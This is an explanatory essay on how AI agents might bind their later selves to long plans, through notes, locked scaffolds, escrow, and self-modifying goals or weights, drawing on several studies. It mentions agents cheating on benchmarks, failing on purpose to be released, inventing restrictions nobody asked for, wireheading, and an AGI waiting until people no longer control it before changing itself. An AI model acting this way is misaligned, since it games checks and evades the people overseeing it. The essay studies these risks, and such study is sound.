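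A broken commitment is easier to detect in an agent than it was in the smokers, who could prepare for a test they knew was coming. A developer can read an agent's memory files and compare them with a log of what it did. This helps the agent only if someone checks and being caught has a consequence. The note could also name a person to inform before abandoning the plan, which would add an outside witness.

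The note lets the later instance drop the plan too easily. It can stop because the reward has vanished, but also because the next step seems like too much work. The earlier instance could list in advance the facts that would justify stopping, much as the Philippine bank did for early withdrawals. The later instance could still stop for other reasons, but it would have to ignore the list or misreport the facts, and either would be visible in the log.

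How much this matters depends on how the plan's costs are distributed. An agent should leave a note for the plan with three costs of 6, because a note takes almost no effort to write and even an unreliable binding is worth having there. The plan with costs of 2, 2 and 12 needs a binding that holds more than 75% of the time, and no experiment so far gives an agent reason to expect a note to hold that often.

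## Can a fixed scaffold hold the plan when the model inside it would change course?

A scaffold can hold an agent to a plan more firmly than a note can if the model cannot edit the code and the code can check whether the agent has done each step. It helps less with steps that need effort or judgement, because code can block other actions but cannot make the model do the work well.

*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) treats planning as a way for the surrounding code to control the agent, as well as an ability of the model. The code can store the plan outside the model's context and include the current step in every call, so the plan survives when the context fills up or a new instance starts. It can also offer only the tools that the current step requires, and withhold a budget, a password or permission to move on until the agent meets a stated condition.

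If the scaffold shows the plan at every step, the model can't delete it but can still ignore it. Removing tools is a stronger constraint because it can block the actions that would depart from the plan. If a step needs no judgement, the code can carry it out without calling the model. Suppose the cost of 12 in the three-step project is a payment. The scaffold can send it at time 3, and the hold probability q is then the reliability of the code. If the 12 is a week of tedious work, the scaffold still has to get the model to do it.

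### How a scaffold checks each step

*StateM* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold for agents that work through the command line. A text file called a runbook divides a job into phases, such as planning, implementation, review and repair, and lists the permitted moves between them. The agent works freely within a phase but has to request each move. The scaffold confirms that the runbook allows the move, tests the conditions for leaving the current phase and saves the agent's progress before it records the new phase and displays the new instructions. If a required check fails, the agent stays in the old phase and can see what is missing.

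A "stop hook" deals with early quitting by running code whenever the agent tries to finish. Unless the job is complete or waiting on something outside the agent's control, the hook returns a list of unmet obligations and prompts the agent to continue. Qin and colleagues warn that this cannot guarantee success, since the agent may repeat a repair that doesn't work until it runs out of time or money. A reluctant agent could also use up its time or money on feeble attempts, much as the Philippine smokers weakened their contracts when they stopped making deposits.

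The checks differ in how much they prove. The scaffold can run a test whose result anyone can reproduce. A person can approve the work, or a second language model can review it. The weakest check is a list that the agent ticks off itself, which records only the agent's own claim and so binds it hardly more than a note would.

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 92.1% of its attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with this scaffold. Its published score in an ordinary scaffold is 83.1%. The researchers then froze the runbook and gave it to a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 95.3% against a published 84.9%. Reviewers flagged nine of its successful runs as possible cheating, and counting those as failures lowers the score to 93.3%.

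Enforcement explains only part of these gains, because the runbook also contained practical advice drawn from earlier failures. On a set of business tasks, runbooks the team wrote the same way raised the average on unseen cases only from 84.7% to 85.2%. The scaffold was designed for agents that lose track of a job, skip checks or stop too soon. The tests did not isolate agents that understood the next step but no longer thought it worthwhile. The frozen runbook does show that one set of checks can remain in place after the model changes.

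### Who can edit the code?

StateM keeps the runbook as an ordinary file in the agent's workspace, where the agent can read it and propose changes. An agent that can edit this file can later delete a check that blocks it, so Qin and colleagues say that weakening or deleting an existing requirement should need approval from someone with greater authority. The agent may add a stricter check during a job if the runbook permits it, and the scaffold records the addition for the user to inspect. The file format does not enforce these rules, so whoever deploys the agent has to set the permissions.

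This rule gives an agent something close to a Ulysses contract. An instance that expects to balk at the third step can add a check that keeps the job from finishing until that step is complete, and a later instance cannot remove the check on its own. The developer still can, so people are able to correct a faulty agent. One risk is that the agent adds a check it should not have. Some of the models in Chu's experiments invented restrictions that their tasks did not contain, and such a restriction would stay in the runbook until someone noticed it.

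If the agent can act outside the protected file, the scaffold also has to control the resources the agent would need to depart from the plan. A locked check on one tool, for example, does little if the agent can do the same thing with another.

### What happened when a researcher removed the plan store

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) measures what an external plan store contributes to an agent that plays interactive games whose workings it has to discover. A language model proposes goals, hypotheses and actions. Ordinary code, called the "Executive", accepts or rejects these proposals, keeps all the records, and compiles a plan for the agent to follow. One setting switches off the plan store and leaves the rest of the scaffold unchanged.

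Arjmandi counted a step as abandonment if the agent neither took the planned action nor hit the planned target. With the store off there was no plan to compare against, so the code computed what the full system would have planned, without showing it to the model. He also tested a second component, which repeats each active goal and the objects it concerns to the model every turn.

| Plan store | Repeated goals | Abandonment | Most planned steps compared in one run |
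|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0.00 | 96 |
| On | Off | 0.00 | 72 |
| Off | On | 1.00 | 394 |
| Off | Off | Undefined | None |

Removing the store raised abandonment from 0.00 to 1.00, even though the model still saw its goals every turn. With both components off, the agent never formed the hypotheses a plan would have needed, so abandonment could not be scored.

With the store off, the model never saw the plan it was "abandoning", so the score of 1.00 shows that it did not arrive at the same plan by itself, not that it gave up a plan it had adopted. Arjmandi also describes the store as "executed by code", so the 0.00 may be due more to reliable code than to the model choosing to comply. The game gave the agent no reason to quit, so neither number is an estimate of q.

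The evidence is also thin. The comparison comes from one game with three runs in each setting, and abandonment could be measured in only two of the three runs without the store. Runs with identical settings varied widely. Across the project, the agent completed no levels in 52 runs, and neither did the simpler agents that Arjmandi used for comparison. The full system kept to its plans, but in a typical run of 400 actions it tested about three theories of the game, all of them wrong.

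### Does a restored value statement keep shaping the work?

A scaffold can also restore a general disposition instead of a specific plan. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) had Claude Opus 5 improve a program over 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes each. Each session started with the code and notes saved by the previous one, but no conversation history. Before every session, the scaffold restored an instruction file containing a short value statement.

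The statements came from a psychological theory of human values. "Openness to change" favored bold changes to the program, and "conservation" favored proven methods. The other two values were "self-enhancement" and "self-transcendence". One control had no value statements, and another had irrelevant text of similar length as a placebo. The researchers ran each version ten times on each of six programming tasks.

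They compared scores using Cliff's δ, which is the chance that a run with the statement scores higher than a run without it, minus the chance that it scores lower. It is 0 when neither group tends to score higher and 1 when every run with the statement scores higher than every run without it.

| Statement | δ against no values, all six tasks | δ on ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | +0.38 | +0.60 |
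| Conservation | −0.27 | −0.64 |
| Self-enhancement | +0.08 | −0.06 |
| Self-transcendence | −0.16 | +0.30 |
| Placebo | −0.06 | +0.12 |

Across all tasks, the results for openness, conservation and self-transcendence were unlikely to be due to chance. Openness beat conservation with a δ of 0.58, which means it won about 79% of the pairings. On ALE-Bench, a programming-contest problem about drawing a polygon, every openness run beat every conservation run. The conservation programs all searched for a polygon column by column, while the openness programs all used more flexible search methods.

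The effect lasted through all 15 sessions, but restoring the statement may not be the only reason. Each session also inherited code written under the same values, and that code may have steered it the way inherited transcripts did in Menon and colleagues' experiments. No group received the statement only at the start, so the experiment couldn't separate the two influences.

A variant on ALE-Bench let the agent revise its own value statement in every session and carry the changes forward, while the safety rules stayed fixed. Each starting statement again had ten runs.

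| Average final score | Statement restored | Agent could revise it |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Gap between the highest and lowest of six groups | 60,383 | 20,391 |

The gap shrank to about a third. Openness fell and conservation rose, both by statistically significant amounts. In a preliminary reading, the revised statements had grown to several times their original length, and most had become highly specific to the task.

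Some of this revision was probably sensible. The agents could see their practice scores, so those told to be cautious may have learned that caution was lowering them. This explanation fits the openness runs less well, since they had the best statement and did worse after revising it. Either way, a statement the agent could edit had less influence by the end than one the scaffold kept restoring.

Firmer wording did not help. When Liang and colleagues rewrote the openness statement as rules that the agent "MUST" follow, the average score fell to 559,659, though the new version was also longer. Limiting what the agent could change had a clearer effect than firmer wording. When the agent could rewrite its whole program in one version of the game 2048, the average scores under different statements were spread over 1.81 standard deviations. When the researchers fixed the program's main engine and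 let the agent adjust only its settings, the spread fell to 0.70. A scaffold that leaves the model fewer choices makes the result depend less on what the model currently favors.

These statements guided choices that the task left open, and the agent had no evident reason to resist them, but a precommitment has to work when the agent has a reason to resist it.

### Can escrow or a contract bind an agent?

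An institution outside the scaffold can also enforce the plan. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses commitment devices that would let agents make credible promises to one another. An agent could use the same devices to bind its own later steps, for example by leaving money with a third party that returns it only if the agent finishes.

| Device | What it can enforce | What it cannot enforce |
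|---|---|---|
| Escrow, in which a third party holds money until someone meets a condition | Loss of the deposit | The work itself, or any loss beyond the deposit |
| Smart contract, a program on a blockchain that moves assets automatically | Transfers of assets it controls, on conditions it can read | Conditions in the physical world, unless a reliable source reports them digitally |
| Legal contract | Duties and damages owed by a person or company | Anything against the agent itself, which is not a legal entity |

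A later instance would find it hard to argue its way out of a smart contract, because the program runs as written. But the contract can act only on information that reaches it, so it could confirm that a payment arrived, but not that a building is in good repair or that a report is good. It therefore works best for plans whose steps leave clear digital records.

Legal contracts work through the people behind the agent. Chan and colleagues propose linking agents to a legal identity, such as their user or the company that runs them. If the agent breaks the contract, that person or company pays. This deters the agent only if it cares about their loss, but it also gives them a reason to keep the agent working, which may enforce the contract more effectively. They can also end the arrangement. Chan and colleagues point out that a user can defeat a commitment built into an agent's weights by shutting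 the agent down.

Escrow has a further problem for an agent with present bias, because the agent pays the deposit now and gets it back later. Suppose the agent in the three-step project also applies its β = ½ to money. If the escrow returns the deposit at time 4, the deposit must exceed 4, as a delayed fine would. But at time 0 the agent values a later refund of 4 at only 2, so even a deposit of 4 would count as a loss of 2 and cancel the plan's value of +2, and the agent will not make the deposit.

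If the escrow instead returns the money as soon as the agent completes the third step, a deposit slightly above 2 is enough. At time 0, the agent counts that deposit as a loss of about 1, which leaves the plan worth about +1, so the agent will accept. A penalty without a deposit would be cheaper still, but someone would have to be able to collect it.

Chan and colleagues also mention assurance contracts, under which a pledge takes effect only if enough others do the same, as on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. In principle, these could help with plans in which each instance will make its sacrifice only if it expects the others to make theirs. But later instances are not yet running when the first one has to decide.

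### What does rigidity cost?

All these devices can hold an agent to a bad plan. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, the central risk of planning everything before acting is that the agent commits early to a plan it cannot carry out.

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared long and short commitments in two simulated worlds, one with a coin to find and one with household objects to move. Some agents guessed what they could not see, planned all the way to the goal, and replanned when an action failed. Others planned only as far as they had observed. The two strategies solved a similar share of the problems. The long planners generally had more failed attempts, but when given accurate odds about the layout of the rooms, they needed around 40% fewer calls to the model.

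Whether commitment helps therefore depends on how reliable the information behind the plan is and how serious a failed action would be. The models were poor at assessing that information. Those that wrote their assumptions into a formal description of the world treated high probabilities almost as certainties, which would be dangerous if the probabilities were wrong.

Huang and colleagues also tried adjustable commitment. In one version, the agent began with long plans and the scaffold switched it to short ones after a fixed number of failures. In the other, the model chose between long and short plans at each point. Both versions were often a reasonable compromise. With the fixed switch, agents that wrote their plans directly had fewer failures than the long planners and made almost as few calls. But in some combinations of model and method, adjustable agents failed more often than both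 the agents that always made long plans and those that always made short ones.

A fixed switch has an advantage as a binding, because the simulator counts the failures and the model cannot change the count by arguing. But an agent that wants to be released could still fail on purpose.

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, studied agents that settle early on one reading of a question. They ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that it had to research. After the third step, they told the model in some runs to commit to a strategy before continuing, and in others gave it neutral text of the same length. They measured variability as the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by the average.

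| Added text | Variability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Neutral filler | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.095 | 90.8% |

The instruction reduced variability by 28% compared with the filler but did not make the answers more accurate. The reduction compared with adding nothing was smaller and could have been due to chance. Mehta and Datta advise against using the instruction generally, because it can reinforce a wrong interpretation.

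Steady behaviour is not evidence of a good plan either. On 21 of the 94 questions in the main analysis, the runs mostly agreed on an answer but were wrong at least 80% of the time. The model's internal activity was about as consistent from run to run on these questions as on those it usually got right. A scaffold that rewards an agent for holding steady would therefore reward some consistent mistakes.

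A scaffold can reduce the drawbacks of a fixed plan by fixing the goal and leaving the plan open. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a "task contract", which sets down at the start the desired outcome, the required evidence and the limits on the agent's authority. The agent can then switch to a more efficient plan, but it cannot lower the standard for accepting the work, even if it stops prioritizing the goal.

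### When an exception becomes an excuse

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, show why it is hard to design a binding that yields to new information but not to reweighing. In their model, a person decides how much to spend now and how much to save. Before choosing, she learns how much she needs the money now, which the model represents by a number θ with an average of 1. Her earlier and later selves value the result differently:

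earlier self: θ × U(spending) + W(savings)

later self: θ × U(spending) + β × W(savings)

U and W measure the benefits of spending and saving, respectively. Both selves agree that a greater need justifies more spending, but the later self gives savings too little weight by the earlier self's standard. If an outsider could verify θ, a contract could set the right amount of spending for each level of need, giving the person both commitment and flexibility.

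The conflict arises when only the later self knows θ. Dividing her formula by β does not change her choices, and it gives (θ/β) × U + W, which is the earlier self's formula for a need of θ/β. With β = ½, a later self whose need is 0.8 wants to spend as much as the earlier self would approve for a need of 1.6. Anyone who sees only her request or her choice cannot tell a real need of 1.6 from a need of 0.8 with present bias, so a rule that allows the extra spending in the first case will also allow it in the second.

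If a scaffold lets a language model leave a plan whenever it gives a good enough explanation, a model that only weighs the plan's drawbacks differently than before can leave by explaining itself well. The model need not be lying, because it may produce the most plausible case for what it now favors and be unable to tell a reason from a rationalisation.

A rule can safely limit requests that exceed what any real need could justify. Suppose the need for money never exceeds 2, but a later self with a need of 1.2 wants to spend as though it were 2.4. The rule can reduce that request without blocking spending that is really needed. Amador and colleagues find that the best rule cuts off a little more than these clearly excessive requests. For many patterns of need, it simply sets a minimum level of saving and allows free choice above it. An agent's scaffold could similarly require a minimum amount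 of work on the plan in each session and let the model allocate the rest of its effort.

Another option is to penalize exceptions. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of the original results and showed that the best arrangement can include "money burning", a penalty that benefits nobody, even when the need is greatest. Their working paper, *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties* (2012), explains that the original analysis had assumed that people withdraw something in every period. A scaffold could let the agent leave the plan if it gives up part of its remaining budget. An agent with a slight preference for leaving would stay, but one with a good reason to leave would still lose part of its budget.

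It is rarely possible to list every exception in advance. Halac and Yared make this point about government budget rules, which cannot specify a policy for every shock, so some discretion may be best. In practice, how well an agent's scaffold works depends on how well it can check claims that its list of exceptions doesn't settle.

The three-step project gives a rough idea of the accuracy required. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the reward vanishes before time 3, and the scaffold releases the agent if it has. Suppose also that an agent that wants to quit will always say the reward has vanished. If the scaffold catches a false claim with probability v and accepts every true one, the plan's value at time 1 is:

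−2 + ½ × (−2 + 0.9 × 8v) = 3.6v − 3

This is positive only if v is above 5/6, so the check has to catch more than five in six false claims. If it accepts whatever the agent says, v is zero and the binding is worthless. A check that catches nine in ten false claims can reject some true ones and still work, but if it rejects more than four in ten true claims, the agent will again refuse to start.

So the evidence for an exception should come from somewhere other than the model requesting it. It could come from a test that the scaffold itself runs, a payment record, or a person who can inspect the facts. Arjmandi's Executive applied a similar principle to beliefs, accepting a theory about the game only after a prediction recorded in advance matched what happened. A plan could likewise record at the start what the agent would expect to see if the reward had vanished.

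### How do scaffolds and outside contracts do on the five tests?

| Binding | Change foreseen? | Independent enforcer? | Can the later self undo it? | Breach detectable? | Way out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan or values restored at every step | Not necessary, since the text is always there | Only for restoring the text | It can ignore the text but not delete it | If someone compares the work with the plan | Open, since nothing compels the model |
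| Checks and limits in locked code | Needed to choose which steps to check | Yes, unless the same model reviews the work | Not directly, but it can make poor attempts | Yes, for results that code can test | Through the developer, or on facts the scaffold can verify |
| Escrow or smart contract | Needed to set the deposit | Yes | Not the deposit, but the user can shut the agent down | Only if the condition leaves a reliable record | Only if the contract includes one |

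Scaffold code is largely independent of the model inside it because code doesn't reconsider the plan. It loses that independence when its check is a review by another instance of the same model. A different model would be a safer reviewer, and a test that involves no model would be safer still.

Foresight matters less when an agent binds its later steps with locked code than with notes. A scaffold can easily check every step, so the agent does not have to predict which ones it will resist. But it must know what a finished step looks like, and Qin and colleagues stress that their scaffold cannot detect a missing requirement if nobody wrote it down.

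Locked code should clear the 75% threshold for the plan with costs of 2, 2 and 12 if the scaffold can either do the step that costs 12 itself or block all other actions by the model until a reliable test shows that the step is complete. If the step is open-ended work that only the model can judge, a model that would change course can pass the check with work that only looks finished, and no experiment has yet measured how often this would happen.

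## Could an agent bind itself by changing its own goals or weights?

An agent that changed its own goals so that it no longer wanted to quit would not need anyone to hold it to its plan. Notes, locked code and deposits only counteract a later self's wish to stop, whereas a change of motive removes it. Odysseus would not have needed ropes if he could have made himself indifferent to the Sirens' song beforehand. People can rarely change their preferences like this, and Miller and Yampolskiy think this is probably why researchers had not modelled agents that make themselves time-consistent.

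### A repair that ties each reward to its date

Miller and Yampolskiy's agent gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1+t). This is why it planned on Monday to wait for 30 units on Wednesday, then took 16 on Tuesday. Their repair changes the weight to:

1/(1 + t + m)

Here m is the number of days since the agent made the change. Each day, t falls by one and m rises by one, so every date keeps the weight it had on the day of the change.

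| When the agent compares | 16 on Tuesday | 30 on Wednesday | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, as it makes the change (m = 0) | ½ × 16 = 8 | ⅓ × 30 = 10 | Wait |
| Tuesday, after the change (m = 1) | ½ × 16 = 8 | ⅓ × 30 = 10 | Wait |
| Tuesday, without the change | 16 | ½ × 30 = 15 | Take the 16 |

The repair makes each later list of discount weights identical to the first, which is the simplest way to meet Lattimore and Hutter's condition for stable plans.

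The repair locks in whatever ranking the agent has when it makes the change. If the agent waits until Tuesday to make it, m is 0 that day and the agent locks in its preference for the 16. The repair also makes the agent more patient over time. Without the repair, tomorrow always counts for half as much as today. A hundred days after the change, the weights for today and tomorrow are 1/101 and 1/102, which are almost equal.

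The same approach would also get an agent with β = ½ to finish the three-step project, which has costs of 2, 2 and 12 and a reward of 20. If the agent makes the change at time 0, it keeps counting everything after that at half, including costs that have become due. Continuing is then worth +2 at time 1, +3 at time 2 and ½ × (20 − 12) = +4 at time 3. Without the change, continuing at time 3 would be worth −2. A less exact change, such as raising β from 0.5 to anything above 0.6, would also work.

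This seems to conflict with Omohundro's view that an AI system would try to preserve its utility function. But he allowed exceptions for changes that would improve how other agents behave. For example, a system vulnerable to blackmail might give itself a dislike of giving in, if the blackmailer could see the change. Miller and Yampolskiy extend the exception to an agent's own later selves, which are in some sense other agents whose behaviour it wants to improve.

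### Why might an agent leave its preferences alone?

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an AGI might not make the repair, at least at first:

1. It may be unable to, perhaps because its creators blocked changes to its goals.
2. It may not want to.
3. It may have another way to bind its later self.
4. It may prefer to wait until people no longer control it, so that they do not learn it can change itself.
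5. It may have something more urgent to do.
6. It may lack a reliable measure of how much time has passed.

Their example of unwillingness is a person who most wants to marry someone extremely charitable but knows that such a spouse will often put strangers first. She could avoid being hurt by no longer minding the neglect, but might feel that this would change too much of herself. An agent whose impatience is closely connected to its other goals could face the same choice.

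As an example of urgency, they imagine an AGI racing to claim resources in an expanding universe, where each nanosecond spent on the repair puts some resources permanently out of reach. In a more ordinary version of this problem, the repair takes effort now and brings benefits later, so a naive agent with present bias may keep intending to make it tomorrow.

Clocks are a problem because, under relativity, elapsed time depends on speed and gravity. If an AGI sent a copy of itself to another star at high speed, the copy would return with a smaller m than the original and might prefer different trade-offs. A later self that was only partly bound might even choose how fast to travel in order to alter its own m. Present agents have a simpler version of this problem, because a new instance with an empty context does not know when the change took place unless the scaffold supplies the date. If it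 wrongly treats m as 0 on Tuesday, it will take the 16 after all.

An agent could also bind its later self by reducing that self's intelligence, resources or access to information. The weakened self would still know what its earlier self wanted, that their preferences mostly agree, and that the earlier self could make much better decisions. It might then follow the old plan to avoid making a serious mistake.

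This kind of deference works better when the later self doubts the facts than when it weighs costs and rewards differently. At time 3 of the three-step project, the agent can be certain that the last step costs 12 and brings a reward of 20, and still prefer to quit because it counts the reward as only 10. Hiding the cost would work better, since an agent that believes the step costs 9 will take it. But that agent would also go ahead if the true cost had risen to 25. Miller and Yampolskiy acknowledge that a less intelligent self may decide badly, and that the method fails when the earlier self can't specify what to do in every likely situation. In a long plan, many situations are likely to arise that the earlier self did not foresee.

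### Which ideal agents keep their goals?

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out mathematically when an agent would choose to change itself. In their model, one part of every action affects the world, and the other selects the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) or utility function for the next step. The agent can make any change at any time, and the researchers judge its performance by its original utility function.

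They compare three kinds of agent, which predict and value the future differently.

| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Makes no difference to the result | Adopts a utility function that gives every outcome the top score |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | Is indifferent to changing itself, so it may do itself harm |
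| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will actually have | Makes only changes that are harmless by its original standard |

Their example is a chess program that discovers a command for setting its own utility to 1 whatever happens. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and at most 1 unit of utility per step, the largest possible total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The hedonistic agent enters the command and gets all 10 without winning a game. The realistic agent predicts that its later self would stop trying to win, and it doesn't enter the command because its present utility function counts wins.

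The proof for the realistic agent goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent's policy at some step is the best one by its original standard. If the agent adopted a policy that would choose worse after some observation it thinks possible, the expected value of its current action would fall. It therefore adopts a policy that is just as good, and the same argument applies at the next step. The guarantee covers only situations the agent can reach by following its own choices.

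Hibbard (2012) had already proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions*. His agent never changes itself if we assume that it keeps its present policy when a change would bring no strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues dropped this assumption. Their realistic agent makes only harmless changes, however it breaks ties.

### Why does the proof not cover an agent that reweighs?

Both proofs assume geometric discounting, so their agents never change how they weigh rewards at different future dates against each other. Everitt and colleagues' model also allows discounting by calendar date, because its utility function can depend on how many steps have passed.

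Hibbard's conclusion that an agent will not modify its discounting depends on this assumption. His general definition of an agent measures discounting from the present, and one of the agents he describes has the same kind of moving window as Lattimore and Hutter's agent. For his proof, he replaces this general discounting with a constant γ because his formulas need it. The proof therefore excludes the agents with the best reason to modify their discounting.

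For the other agents, the proof fails at the claim that a policy which is best now will still be best later by the original standard. If Miller and Yampolskiy's agent keeps applying 1/(1+t) afresh at each choice, it will take the 16 on Tuesday, which is worth 8 by Monday's standard. If it fixes its later policy on Monday instead, it will get the 30, which is worth 10 by that standard. So an agent that reasons as the realistic agent does, but reweighs, gains 2 by changing itself.

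After the repair, each discount weight is tied to a date, so the proof applies again. The agent should therefore make the change once and then protect it.

Like a naive agent, Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent assumes that it will follow Monday's plan on Tuesday. It therefore expects a value of 10 with or without the repair and has no reason to make it.

### What if the agent makes small mistakes?

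The realistic agent always makes the best choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied an agent that is only nearly perfect. At the start, it may choose any action, including a change to its own policy, whose discounted value is within ε of the best. Compared with keeping its first policy, its expected loss from step t onwards can be as large as:

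ε/γ^(t−1), up to a ceiling of 1/(1 − γ)

The loss can grow over time because the agent discounts later losses. At the first step, the agent weights a loss at step t by γ^(t−1), so an agent that tolerates an error of ε at the start will tolerate a loss of up to ε/γ^(t−1) at step t. The loss can't exceed the most that the agent could earn from then on.

If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the largest possible loss is about 0.03 at step 11 and 1.9 at step 51. It reaches its ceiling of 10 at step 67. If γ is 0.99, the ceiling is 100, and the loss cannot reach it until step 918. These are worst cases, but Tětek and colleagues construct an example that comes close to them.

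Errors in what the agent knows do not build up in the same way. Tětek and colleagues show that an agent with a slightly wrong utility function, discount factor or set of beliefs about the world loses no more when it can modify itself than when it can't. For example, if its utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step and γ is 0.9, it loses at most 0.2 from any step onwards. The agent keeps making the best choice by its nearly correct standard, so it has no reason to adopt a worse standard.

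The growing loss matters for long plans because their reward comes late, and a geometric discounter starts out with the least reason to guard against late mistakes. An agent that changed its preferences once and then lost the ability to change them again would avoid the problem. If it kept that ability, later changes could slowly undo the first.

### How precisely can training install a disposition?

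All these models give the agent an explicit utility function to rewrite. A language model has no line of code that holds a goal or a discount formula, so nobody can just add an m. Its patience, if it has any, comes from all its weights together. Rios-Sialer and colleagues shifted one small model's answers towards the long term, but they did not test whether an agent would finish a plan.

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break models into understandable components and fully explain how they produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey also writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape the character of Anthropic's Claude models often change their behaviour only in narrow contexts.

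In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how far different kinds of training carry over. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model could advance its goal by acting unethically, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples, whose sizes are given in tokens (the word fragments that models process).

| Extra training | Amount | Unethical choices in the dilemmas |
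|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with responses that reason more about values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set with such reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Examples that only showed the model what to do had a small effect, even though they closely resembled the test. Examples that also explained the choice worked much better. The advice conversations were the least like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only commented. Yet with about one twenty-eighth of the data, they matched the largest set's result. Their quality was crucial, and when Kutasov and colleagues skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the model chose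 badly 19% of the time.

Training on close copies of the test lowered the test score but did not reduce misconduct in separate audits. The advice conversations did better in an older version of those audits. In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's values and on stories of AIs behaving well, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. So a disposition can survive some further training, but good results on cases similar to the training data are weak evidence that it will appear in other cases.

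An agent bound in this way would probably face its hardest test in an unfamiliar situation. A developer could train a model on thousands of examples of finishing tedious tasks, but the one very demanding step in a real plan may not resemble any of them. The results suggest that the examples should explain why finishing matters. By contrast, Holton's account of resolutions suggested leaving reasons out of a written note, since they might prompt a later instance to reconsider the plan. Reasons may be more useful in training because they help shape the motives the model will have when it reconsiders.

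A changed disposition need not be perfectly reliable. Suppose the agent in the three-step project repairs its preferences, and the repair is certain to work on the first two steps but works on the third only with probability q. At time 1 the repaired agent values the plan at:

½ × (−2 − 2 + 8q) = 4q − 2

The agent therefore starts if q is above 1/2. An outside binding on the last step alone had to hold more than 3/4 of the time, because the unrepaired agent still gave extra weight to the cost due at time 1. If the repair plainly fails at the first step, the agent never starts and so loses nothing. A repair does harm when it works on the low-cost steps but fails on the high-cost one, after the agent has already spent 4. This is the failure to expect if training generalises poorly.

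The effects of training can also spread too far. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts two experiments. Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to give birds their nineteenth-century names, and it began to express nineteenth-century views on other subjects. Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on tasks that encouraged cheating. It cheated on graded tasks, but elsewhere it behaved no worse than the ordinary model unless a prompt made the situation look like a graded task. Training a model to finish its plans could likewise make it stubborn about everything, or make it persist only in tasks that resemble its training.

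Earlier training affects the result too. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual fine-tuning on examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had seen. A set of examples that made one model persistent might therefore affect the next model differently.

Tests can only partly show whether a change has worked. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet, so developers rely on more limited tests. A model may also recognise a test and act differently. Yet OpenAI found that models that scored better on one such test also tended to behave better in real use. A developer could use similar tests to compare ways of making an agent persistent, but the scores would not give the exact chance that the agent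 would take the expensive step.

### Can a model rewrite its own weights?

Researchers have recently given models some control over their own training. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model writes its own training examples and can specify settings for the update. Ordinary fine-tuning then makes the change permanent. The researchers rewarded the model for updates that improved its later performance, and tested it on absorbing new facts and learning tasks from a few examples.

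Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, had a model edit its weights directly, without a training step. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, access to its own weights, its graded answers to maths problems and a limited number of test runs. The model diagnosed its own failures and wrote new values for some of its weights. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 percentage points. Part of the improvement came from finishing more of its answers, since the original model sometimes failed to finish and on one problem repeated the same sentence 549 times without answering.

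The smaller models in the same family could not do this. The 2B model made no edit, and the 4B and 9B models damaged themselves. The 9B model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The 27B model was more cautious and withdrew its edit in five of its first eight sessions with an added check on reserved problems. An agent that tried to bind itself by editing its weights would need at least the 27B model's skill and restraint, or it could destroy the abilities its plan depends on.

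In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) repeated the process over five generations, with each edited model writing the next edit. They accepted an edit only if it improved the score on a hidden set of problems. Accuracy on maths problems outside the process rose from 76.30% to 77.75%. A fixed outside test like this can stop slightly bad changes from building up into the kind of losses that Tětek and colleagues describe, at least in the ability it measures.

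These edits changed skills rather than goals. A maths problem has a right answer, so the researchers could check an edit immediately. It is much harder to check in advance whether a model will still want to finish a burdensome step when it gets there. If the edit also changes how the model judges its own edits, its later approval is poor evidence that the edit did what the model originally intended.

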